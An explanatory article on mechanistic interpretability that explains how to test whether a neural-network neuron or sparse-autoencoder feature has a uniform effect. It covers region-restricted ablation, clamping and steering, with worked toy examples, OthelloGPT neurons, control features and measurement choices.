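# Region-restricted ablation and steering: testing whether a feature of a neural network has one uniform effect

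## Features, interventions and why an average effect can mislead

Region-restricted ablation and steering is a method for testing what one part of a neural network does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. A researcher picks one part, called a feature, collects the inputs that activate it, and sorts them into subsets. For each subset, the researcher switches the feature off or changes its value and measures how the network's output changes. If the output changes in the same way in every subset, one description of the feature's effect may cover all its inputs. If the changes differ, any single description will be wrong for some inputs, and the feature may take part in more than one rule.

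### The internal state of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector, called the residual stream, is the model's internal state at that position. The model's layers add to it one after another. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

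A neuron is one unit of an MLP. It has an input weight vector w_in and an output weight vector w_out. If h is the state that reaches the MLP, the neuron's activation is

a = g(w_in · h + b)

where b is a constant and g is a function that turns negative values into zero or something close to it. The neuron then adds a · w_out to the state. After training, w_out never changes. The input affects only the number in front of it.

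Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes the individual neuron a less natural unit of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.

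Polysemanticity can also lower a network's loss without any superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. Their network has a single on-off neuron and receives four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two kinds of input.

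### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the model's state in terms of units that are easier to interpret. It approximates a state x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its write direction (also called the decoder vector), and b is a constant vector. In the basic design, an encoder computes each activation as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, so only a few features are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in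 the state, leaving the rest unexplained by the dictionary.

A feature adds the product of its activation and its write direction to the sum, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the sum unchanged. Templeton and colleagues fix the scale by dividing each write direction by its length and multiplying the activation by that length. A reader who doesn't know which convention applies can't tell how large an activation of 5 is.

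A neuron and an SAE feature thus have the same form, an activation times a fixed write direction, and the test applies to both. In each case, one set of weights reads from the state and determines whether the neuron or feature fires, and a different set writes to the state when it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) centres its analysis of SAEs on this separation.

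### Ablation, clamping and steering

To find out what a feature does, a researcher changes its contribution and runs the rest of the model as usual. Write h for the state, a for the feature's activation on the present input and d for its write direction. Ablation removes the contribution:

h′ = h − a · d

Some researchers set the activation to a neutral value such as its average instead of zero, and then subtract only the difference. Clamping sets the activation to a chosen constant c, whatever the input:

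h′ = h + (c − a) · d

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the write direction on top of whatever is already there:

h′ = h + α · d

Ablation to zero is clamping with c = 0. Steering changes every input by the same amount, while ablation changes each input in proportion to how strongly the feature fires. With clamping, even the sign of the change can differ between inputs. If c is 5, an input with activation 8 loses 3 units of the write direction and an input with activation 1 gains 4. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose steering with α = 1 to avoid such flips. If a feature fires strongly in one subset and weakly in another, clamping can produce opposite effects in the two subsets even when the feature does the same thing in both.

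Ablating a feature also differs from directional ablation, which *AbsTopK* (2025) lists alongside clamping. Directional ablation removes the state's entire component along d, including the contributions of other features.

The downstream effect of an intervention is the change it causes in later activations or in the logits. For logits,

Δ(x) = logits after the intervention − logits before it

which is a list with one entry per possible next token. After an ablation, a negative entry means that the feature had been raising that token's logit.

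Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* why Δ can differ between subsets even though the intervention always subtracts a multiple of the same vector. The immediate change in the state has a fixed direction, but later attention layers, MLPs and a final normalisation transform it in ways that depend on the rest of the context. So if a feature raises one token in one setting and a different token in another, the difference arises in these later steps. A conditional rule of the form "if these conditions hold, change the output in this way" is therefore a property of the feature together with the layers that follow it.

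### A feature as an OR of ANDs

A feature with several triggers can be roughly described in logical terms. Each trigger is a set of conditions that must all hold at once (an AND), and the feature fires if any one of the sets holds (an OR). *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a neuron in a trained network that reacts positively to four pairs of inputs (x₃ with x₁₁, x₀ with x₄, x₇ with x₁₅, and x₁ with x₁₄). The neuron only approximates this logic, because x₃ and x₄ together also give it some positive signal even though they come from different pairs. The network can still separate the two cases because x₃ and x₁₁ overlap in six neurons, while x₃ and x₄ overlap in only two.

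Larger examples come from the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc and flips any line of opposing discs caught between it and another of the player's own. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes many of its neurons as ORs of ANDs.

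Neuron L1N421 (number 421 in layer 1, counting layers from 0) is about as simple as such neurons get, because it computes a single AND. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the neuron shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the player who just moved. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* reads this update off the neuron's output weights and checks the conditions in 50 games. The neuron fired whenever a player took A4, except in the six games in which B4 or C4 was still blank.

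In seven other games, B4 or C4 held a disc that should have counted as "mine". The neuron still fired and pushed the record in the wrong direction, and later layers corrected it. The rule is therefore rough, but correct often enough to be useful. The seven games also show how a neuron can write the same output on every input and still have different effects downstream, because later layers reversed that output in some games and kept it in others.

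Suppose, by contrast, that a hypothetical neuron fires under L1N421's conditions and also when a player has just taken H4 with G4 and F4 occupied. Its write direction contains the updates for both cases, one for B4, C4 and D4 and one for G4, F4 and E4, so it writes both every time it fires. If later layers cancel whichever update does not fit the board, removing the neuron will change the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 in one group of games and of G4, F4 and E4 in the other. This neuron is a composite feature, meaning that it takes part in two or more different conditional rules.

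A feature's active set is all the inputs on which it fires. Researchers choose the threshold for firing. Hoang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Singh and colleagues, in one version of their method, count a neuron as on when its activation is above a tenth of its maximum. A region is a subset of the active set containing the inputs that meet a stated condition. For the invented neuron, "A4 was the last move" and "H4 was the last move" would define natural regions.

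### What an average hides

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the contexts where it activates most strongly and asking a language model to summarise what they share. Liu and Deng call this the dominant procedure. The summary may not fit the contexts where the feature activates more weakly, which are far more numerous. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this objection to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". To check the label, researchers often intervene on the feature across a sample of inputs and report the average effect.

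Consider four features whose ablation lowers the logit of some token by 1.0 on average. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Effect in region 1 | Effect in region 2 | Share of inputs in each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1.0 | −1.0 | 50% / 50% | −1.0 |
| Q | −2.0 | 0 | 50% / 50% | −1.0 |
| R | −4.0 | +2.0 | 50% / 50% | −1.0 |
| S | −0.2 | −8.2 | 90% / 10% | −1.0 |

The average effect does not show how these features differ across regions. Only P has a uniform effect, meaning the same effect in every region within a stated tolerance. Q matters in half of its inputs, and S has nearly all its effect in only a tenth of its inputs. R supports the token in one region and suppresses it in the other.

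The average effect also depends on the sample. It equals p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of inputs in each region and μ₁ and μ₂ are the regional effects. If 90% of R's inputs in a new set of texts fall in region 1, R's average moves from −1.0 to −3.4, even though the network hasn't changed. If only one third fall in region 1, the average is exactly zero, so R appears to have no effect even though it has one on every input. P's average is −1.0 in both cases.

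Averaging the sizes of the effects without their signs prevents the cancellation, but it gives R a score of 3.0 and hides the fact that R pushes in both directions. Duan therefore reports the average size of a feature's effects separately from the consistency of their direction. A wide spread of individual effects would be a warning sign, but it could reflect either two distinct behaviours or ordinary variation between contexts. Telling these apart requires splitting the inputs by some condition and checking whether the effects differ between the groups.

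### Why a feature fires and what it does

It is easy to confuse the question of whether a feature fires for one reason with the question of whether it has one effect. Bricken and colleagues list the two separately, asking that researchers be able to interpret both the conditions under which a feature is active and its downstream effects. Templeton and colleagues also try to establish that the relevant concept is present when a feature fires and, as a separate claim, that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour.

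What activates a feature often differs from what it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two for 215 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B that had well-supported descriptions of both, and found that the descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features. One feature fires on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", a link for which they found no explanation. A language model helped to sort the pairs, so the exact percentage depends partly on what it judged to be the same concept. The figure measures mismatches between trigger and effect, which can occur even when the effect is uniform, as with a feature that promotes beach resorts at every mention of tourism.

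Neurons in an Othello model can also share a trigger but have different effects. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how exclusively they fire when square G2 has just flipped. The top four all had this trigger, but the output of the first two marked G2 as "theirs", while the next two did other things related to G2.

A feature can also have several triggers and one effect. For example, the toy neuron that fires on both A and B contributes the same even split between two tokens whether A or B triggered it. Neuron L1N1411 in OthelloGPT may be another example. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) infers from the neuron's weights that it fires when a disc lands on any of three squares along one diagonal, and finds that it marks D3 as flipped. This interpretation is tentative because Maar's wider test of such single-neuron flipping rules beat its baseline only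 in later layers, where it left many neurons in place.

The reverse case, in which a feature has many effects for one reason, arises with copying. Hoang and colleagues discuss features that support an operation such as finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeating what came next. If such a feature helps the model copy "enlarged" in one text and "find" in another, removing it lowers a different logit in each text, although the same rule explains both effects.

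Comparing an intervention's effects across regions directly measures what a feature does, but gives only indirect evidence about why it fires. Different effects in two regions could come from either a composite feature or a copying feature. Equal effects don't rule out several unrelated triggers, which the toy neuron has. To determine why a feature fires, a researcher also has to examine the input side, either through the weights that read from the state, as in the case study of L1N421, or through the feature's response to inputs that meet one set of conditions and not the other.

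## The test step by step

For every input in a feature's active set, the test runs the same model with and without the feature changed and compares the results. An unmodified model produces the same logits each time it processes the same text, so any difference between the runs comes from the intervention. A clinical trial can't make this comparison for each patient, because a patient can't be both treated and untreated at the same time.

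### From the active set to a comparison

A feature can fire at several tokens in one text, so each member of its active set is a text paired with a token position. Hoang and colleagues analyse a feature's effects only if its active set has at least eight members. In one of their SAEs, 7,715 of 12,900 candidate features met this minimum.

The sample should include weak activations as well as strong ones. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) sort a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and draw 100 examples, favouring bins that hold few activations. Such a sample covers the whole range of strengths, but rare, strong activations count for more in its averages than they would in ordinary text.

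The researcher then defines the regions, before running any intervention. Medical statisticians follow similar rules when they divide patients into subgroups. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* requires that the trait defining a subgroup precede randomisation. The same order matters here because an intervention alters later activations, so a condition read from the modified run could move an input from one region to another. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* adds that the analysis plan should name the subgroups and the expected direction of the effect, because enough searching will turn up a sensible-looking subgroup in most trials. Similarly, an active set can be divided in countless ways, and some division will show a difference by luck.

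Now let z be the feature's activation at the chosen token, d its write direction and h the model's internal state. Let 1_R(x) be a switch that equals 1 if input x belongs to region R and 0 if it doesn't. Ablation restricted to R is

h′ = h − 1_R(x) · z · d

and clamping to a value v, restricted to R, is

h′ = h + 1_R(x) · (v − z) · d

Outside R, the switch is 0, so the state does not change. For an SAE feature, a researcher can also set the activation to zero inside the SAE and rebuild the state from the remaining features. Liu and Deng note that this amounts to subtracting z · d once. Clamping works the same way. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, includes a variant of clamping that raises the activation to v only if it is below v, so it never lowers the activation.

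The researcher records the change in every logit, Δ(x), and averages it over the n_R inputs in each region:

μ_R = (1 / n_R) · (sum of Δ(x) over all x in R)

To compare two regions A and B, the researcher looks at the size and the direction of these averages separately. The size is the length of μ_R as a vector, ‖μ_R‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The usual measure of direction is the cosine,

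cos(μ_A, μ_B) = (μ_A · μ_B) / (‖μ_A‖ ‖μ_B‖)

The cosine similarity between the two effects equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. An effect is uniform if its size and direction both match between regions, within a tolerance chosen beforehand. The results depend on the choice of token, baseline and replacement value, and a statistical test is needed to check whether a difference exceeds chance variation.

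Hoang and colleagues also calculate a length and a direction for each input. If these individual effects are large but a region's average is close to zero, the region may contain two kinds of case.

### Choosing the regions

Regions are easiest to define using labels the texts already have. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, group prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens, and define every effect within one group. They do this because, when they pooled a task's groups, differences between answers and lengths typically accounted for most of the statistical association between a feature and the output.

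Labels can also lead to a comparison that only resembles the test. *LangFIR* (2026) identifies SAE features specific to one language in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the directions of Portuguese features made the model worse at predicting Portuguese and had a negligible effect on other languages. Such features are close to zero on text in other languages, so that text lies at the edge of the active set or outside it. The experiment therefore compares texts where the features are on with texts where they are off. This is good evidence that the features matter specifically for Portuguese, but it doesn't test whether their effect differs between two kinds of Portuguese text.

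Another option is to vary the format of a prompt while keeping the problem the same. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) presents the same calculation in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. The correct answer is the same in all three regions, which removes one reason for the logits to move differently. Because the prompts differ in length, the paper examines the neurons at the final token of each. It keeps only problems that the model solves, so its results describe successful calculations.

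Regions can differ in more than the property that defines them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided a model's vocabulary into bands by how often each token occurs in the training data. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, and either property could affect the model. They therefore used only lowercase words and matched the mix of word lengths across four bands, which left 703 words in each. They analysed the band of the rarest words separately because it had only 97 lowercase words, and including it would have shrunk the other four drastically.

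A researcher who already suspects that a feature serves two rules can use each rule's conditions to define a region. This choice comes closest to the definition of a composite feature. Singh and colleagues obtained the conditions for their Othello neurons from decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Each path through a tree that ends in high activation gives one set of conditions, which defines a candidate region. The trees are at most four questions deep, so they can miss a rule with five conditions.

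Dividing the active set by activation strength doesn't require knowing what the feature means. But ablation makes a larger edit where the feature fires more strongly, so the effect will usually be larger there even if the feature follows a single rule. Regions defined in other ways can also differ in activation strength, and matching them on activation removes this problem.

A researcher who has no hypothesis can use clustering to find one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes texts that strongly activate a feature, converts each into a numerical summary of its meaning, and groups similar summaries. Texts with similar meanings can still activate the feature through different parts of the network, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues group texts by what caused the activation. They study transcoder features, which resemble SAE features but come from a network trained to imitate an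 MLP layer. For each text, they list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation, then cluster the texts by how much their lists overlap.

In Gemma-2-2B, this method found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. One layer-21 feature had a cluster of anatomical texts, in which it helped the model predict body parts, and another cluster whose causes included features for dashes and hyphenated expressions. Such clusters would make natural regions for an ablation test. They are based on the feature's inputs, so a difference in effects between them would be new information. However, the number of clusters doesn't reliably show how many rules a feature follows. At one setting of the algorithm, a feature for colour words split into a cluster for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and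 bags, with white flowers and a grey mouse left over. A slightly looser setting put them all together, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider the clearer description.

One can also define regions by clustering the intervention effects themselves, but these regions differ in their effects by construction, so the differences need testing on fresh data.

### Control features and control regions

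Suppose that ablating a feature changes the logits by 3.0 in region A and by 1.0 in region B. The feature may do more in A, or the model may be uncertain in A, so that any edit easily changes its output. Ablating other features on the same inputs helps to distinguish these explanations. If ablating these control features changes the logits by 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, region A appears to magnify every edit about threefold, and the original difference is weak evidence that the feature itself acts differently in the two regions. The direction of the logit change needs the same check, since the effects of unrelated features may also differ in direction between A and B.

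Control features should resemble the target. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates sets of features together and compares them with random sets of the same size. Hoang and colleagues also match their control sets on how often and how strongly the features fire. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words and the model has to recall the right label. Removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average over 20 trials. Liu and Deng pair each feature with another from the same layer that has a matched norm and fires at the same position. This tests whether any edit of that size at that token would have had the same effect.

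For steering, a random direction can replace a control feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scaled random directions to disturb the internal state as much as the feature directions did. In three models, only the feature directions harmed performance on unrelated tasks, so the damage depended on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

A control region is a set of inputs on which the hypothesis predicts little or no effect. Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of discs that make the same square a legal move, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons that respond to one pattern to zero, both in positions with only that pattern and in positions with only the other. To keep the comparison fair, they used patterns equally far from the centre of the board and randomly chose which would be the control. They did not filter positions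 by whether the neurons were firing, so a weak effect in the control region could partly reflect neurons that were already off. A test for composite features therefore needs the feature to be active in both regions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues use different controls in their study of circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that suffice for a task. These controls apply equally to features. They chose the settings of their search algorithm on a mixed sample from all four frequency bands, so that the settings weren't tailored to any one band. They also repeated the search three times per band with fresh words, which showed how much the results vary within a band. Circuits from different bands looked different but worked about equally well on one another's inputs.

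A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known rules. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the method correctly detected a difference. Researchers can check a region test in the same way, using a feature they have built to follow two rules.

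### Where to edit and where to measure

The switch 1_R(x) restricts the intervention to a region. A researcher might instead ablate the feature wherever it fires and restrict the measurement by averaging the changes only over positions in R. The two methods give the same result if the feature fires once in each text, but they can give very different results if one text contains positions from both regions.

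Editing the state at an early token also affects later tokens through attention. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every position. For each later position, it uses the keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds up the values with those weights. The edit changes the early token's keys and values in the following layers, and these feed into the computation at later tokens.

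*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) traced this path by editing a model's state once, just before a numerical answer. The edit could change the keys and values at that position in layers 30 to 35, but not those in earlier layers or at earlier positions. Swapping the changed entries between runs transferred the next-token probabilities and the rest of the answer exactly, while swapping entries at the preceding position had no effect. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same mechanism, changing stored keys and values once to steer all the text that follows.

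Suppose a feature fires at token 3, in region A, and again at token 9, in region B, and a researcher measures one logit at token 9. Ablating the feature only at token 9 lowers the logit by 1, ablating it only at token 3 lowers it by 2, and ablating it at both lowers it by 3. A researcher who ablates the feature everywhere and measures at token 9 will record an effect of −3 for region B, although two thirds of it came from the edit in region A. In a real network, the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect.

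The delayed effect of token 3 is real and belongs to region A. It counts if the researcher wants the feature's effect on everything that follows, but not if they want only its effect on the next token. Either way, it is better to keep the results for each position separate until the end, because effects of opposite sign cancel when they are added together. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out this problem in automatic methods for finding circuits, which commonly add up effects over positions.

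According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), an edit can have a delayed effect only if it can change a key or value that later steps will read. An edit made after the last attention layer therefore stays at its own position, while one in the middle of the network can spread.

The cleanest design makes both the edit and the measurement at the same single position in each text, as Hoang and colleagues do. It may understate the feature's total contribution, because an edit at the last token does not remove information that attention has already carried forward from earlier tokens where the feature also fired.

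Steering methods that switch on under a condition involve a similar choice between checking the condition once per input and checking it at every step. *GAPS* (2026) describes methods of both kinds. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) checks the condition once, on the prompt, and if it holds, adds the steering vector at every later step. The region there consists of whole prompts, but the edit covers many tokens, so it is hard to tell which token's edit produced a measured result.

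### Why differences in direction arise in later layers

Because d is fixed, the edits that ablation makes at a single position are parallel on all inputs in the active set and can differ only in length.

Suppose that everything after the feature amounted to multiplying the state by one fixed matrix M. Then the change in the logits would be

Δ(x) = −z(x) · M d

on every input. Every effect would be a positive multiple of the same vector, −M d, and no choice of regions could produce averages pointing in different directions. If the averages do differ in direction, then some later computation must have treated the same kind of edit differently depending on the context. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the text, and an MLP neuron can because it responds only above a threshold.

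For small edits, a matrix that varies with the input can stand in for M:

Δ(x) ≈ −z(x) · J(x) d

J(x) is the Jacobian on input x, a table of how fast each logit responds to a small change in each entry of the state. The effect's size can differ between regions because of z(x) or J(x), but its direction can differ only because of J(x).

The size of an edit therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one SAE feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Removing another, an edit four times as large, barely changed it. Slopes predicted both results well. Across four model-SAE pairs, they correctly predicted the sign of the effect for 91% to 97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect.

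Guo and colleagues also show that averaging an ablation's effect involves more than an average edit and an average slope. For one logit, let s(x) be its slope along d. To a first approximation,

average effect = −(average z) · (average s) − (covariance of z and s)

The covariance is positive if the feature tends to fire more strongly where the model is more sensitive to it. Take two regions of two inputs each, with activations of 1 and 3. If the slopes are 1 and 3 in the first region, the average effect of ablation is −(1 + 9)/2 = −5. If the slopes are 3 and 1 in the second, it is −(3 + 3)/2 = −3. The effects differ even though both regions have an average activation of 2 and an average slope of 2. Steering adds the same amount to the activation on every input, so the covariance term vanishes.

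The argument from a fixed direction applies only to one feature at one position. Several features together add a mixture of vectors whose proportions change with the input. If a researcher ablates one feature at every token, the full edit is a multiple of d at each position, and these multiples differ between texts. The effects at the final token could then point in different directions partly because the feature fired at different positions.

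### A worked example

A very small invented network shows how fixed writing and conditional reading produce different effects. A feature fires with z = 1 whenever either of two conditions, a and b, is present. Two later units read the feature together with one condition each:

u₁ = ReLU(z + a − 1)  and  u₂ = ReLU(z + b − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 0 or 1, u₁ is on only if z and a are both 1, so it computes "z AND a". Likewise, u₂ computes "z AND b". The two logits are L₁ = 3u₁ and L₂ = 3u₂.

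In region A, a = 1 and b = 0. The first unit is u₁ = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and the second is u₂ = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the logits are (3, 0). Setting z to 0 gives u₁ = ReLU(0) = 0 and u₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0, so both logits become 0. In region B, a = 0 and b = 1, so the two units swap values, and the logits are (0, 3) before z is set to 0 and (0, 0) after. Clamping z to 2 in region A gives u₁ = ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2 and u₂ = ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, so the logits are (6, 3).

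| (L₁, L₂) | Region A | Region B | Average, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, z = 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Ablated, z = 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Change from ablation | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Clamped, z = 2 | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Change from clamping | (+3, +3) | (+3, +3) | (+3, +3) |

Ablation lowers z by 1 in both regions. The effects both have size 3, and the cosine between them is 0. The pooled average suggests that the feature supports both tokens moderately, but it does not do so in either region.

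The example also shows why it helps to record every logit. A researcher who measured only L₁ would conclude that the feature has an effect in A but none in B. One who measured only the sum of the logits would find −3 in both regions and conclude that the effect is uniform.

Overlap between the regions makes their average effects more similar. When a and b are both present, ablation changes the logits by (−3, −3). Suppose region A contains every input with a, region B contains every input with b, and a fifth of the inputs in each region contain both. The regional averages become (−3, −0.6) and (−0.6, −3), and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.38. Leaving out the shared inputs, as Singh and colleagues did with their board patterns, returns the cosine to 0.

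Clamping to 2 hides the difference completely. In region A, u₂ is normally off because b is missing, but the extra activation makes up for that, so both units respond equally to the increase. Steering with one extra unit of d gives the same result, since z is 1 in both regions.

In this network, even a slight increase in z hides the difference, because the idle unit is exactly at its threshold. Replacing the −1 in both units with −1.5 makes the change more gradual. Ablation then gives (−1.5, 0) in A and (0, −1.5) in B. Clamping to 1.2 gives (+0.6, 0) and (0, +0.6), which still separates the regions completely. Clamping to 2 gives (+3, +1.5) and (+1.5, +3), with a cosine of 0.8, and clamping to 5 raises the cosine to 0.99, so context matters less as the clamp gets stronger. Large models can also behave differently under strong steering. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*,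 steering features whose strongest contexts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer" produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

Now suppose that a single unit, u = ReLU(z), replaces the two later ones, with L₁ = 3u and L₂ = 0. The feature still has two triggers, a in region A and b in region B. Ablation changes the logits by (−3, 0) in both regions, and clamping to 2 changes them by (+3, 0) in both. The effect is uniform at every strength because the later unit receives only z, which is 1 in both regions. Comparing the effects of ablation therefore can't reveal the two triggers.

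## Where and how the effect is measured

To compare a feature's effect in two regions, a researcher has to choose a token at which to intervene, a value to replace the activation with, and a number to summarise the change in the output. Any of these choices can affect the two regions unequally, which can create an apparent difference where the effect is uniform or hide a real one.

### The token where the feature fires hardest

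A feature can fire at hundreds of tokens in a collection of texts, and most researchers measure its effect at the token with the highest activation. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the SAE determines which token this is. A second SAE trained on the same model assigns slightly different activations, so the same feature may peak at a different token. Two published effects can then differ only because they were measured at different tokens.

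Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and six on the smaller Gemma-3-1B to separate the influence of position from that of the SAE. SAEs with different random starting values learn largely different features, so the six for each model shared the same starting values to let a given feature number refer to the same feature in all six. Each SAE differed in one training choice, such as a lower learning rate, fewer active features per token or a different order of the training text. Noël ablated each feature and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

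On 384 sequences of text, two SAEs agreed on a feature's top token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Choosing randomly among the tokens where the feature fires would have given 3.5% agreement in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% on 96 sequences to 10.0% on 1,536, because more text offered more candidate tokens. The problem also affects Google's publicly released SAEs, which were trained on far more data. When Noël matched features between pairs of these SAEs by write direction, the pairs agreed on the top token for 30% to 48% of the matched features.

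Noël then separated out the part of the variance in measured effects that reflects how much a particular feature's effect depends on the SAE, beyond any general tendency of that SAE to give large or small effects. This part would naturally be read as disagreement between the SAEs about the feature. When effects were measured at each SAE's own top tokens, it made up 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. For the same features at tokens common to all six SAEs, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another rule for choosing the common tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the size of the drop in Gemma-3-1B depends partly on the rule. The common-token figures cover only features that fire in every SAE at a common token.

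The token at which a feature was measured mattered more than the choice of SAE. In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, 67.4% of the variance was between tokens, for the same feature and SAE. The token's place in the sequence, the activation and its rank together explained only 0.5% of this variation, so a researcher can't correct for position with a simple formula.

A region test usually uses the same SAE for every region, but the kind of token where the feature fires hardest can still differ between regions. Suppose a feature for legal language fires on nouns and full stops, and ablating it lowers a logit by 3 at a noun and by 1 at a full stop in any legal text. If the activation peaks on nouns in contracts and on full stops in court rulings, measuring at the token with the highest activation gives a drop of 3 for contracts and 1 for court rulings, even though the effect at each kind of token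 is the same in both regions. Choosing the token by a rule that refers to the text, such as "the sentence's last noun at which the feature fires", avoids this false difference. Measuring several tokens per region also shows how much the effect varies between them, which affects how confidently a researcher can say that two regions differ.

Choosing inputs by their activation produced misleading results in interpretability research well before SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons of BERT, an early transformer. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 suggested that it responded to song titles. In a dataset of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top sentences were unrelated to song titles. Many neurons showed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed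 from one dataset to another. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that covers this work, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

The survey also reports that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's internal states. So if a researcher takes region A from one dataset and region B from another, the effects may differ for reasons unrelated to the condition that defines the regions. Drawing both regions from the same mix of datasets removes this explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating experiments on several datasets, which for a region test means checking that the difference between A and B appears within each dataset.

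### The replacement value

The value that replaces an activation can be zero, the average activation over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation), or the activation on another input (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary choice because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. An attention head, for example, may almost never output zero. Zero is easier to justify for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens by design.

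*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two methods should give similar results when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the loss of grammatical accuracy under the two methods in several language models. In five models with average activations near zero, the correlation between the two losses ranged from 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, it was 0.541.

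In a hobbyist's experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation and mean ablation of the same attention head changed a feature's activation in opposite directions. The experimenter wanted to know which head drives an SAE feature that fires when a word or phrase repeats. Setting the output of head 3 in layer 12 to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit linking the two. Replacing the output with its mean over the same inputs raised the activation by 7%. For another head and a feature related to parallel phrasing, both methods gave a drop of about 30%. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, but it shows that a result obtained with zero ablation alone may not hold under mean ablation.

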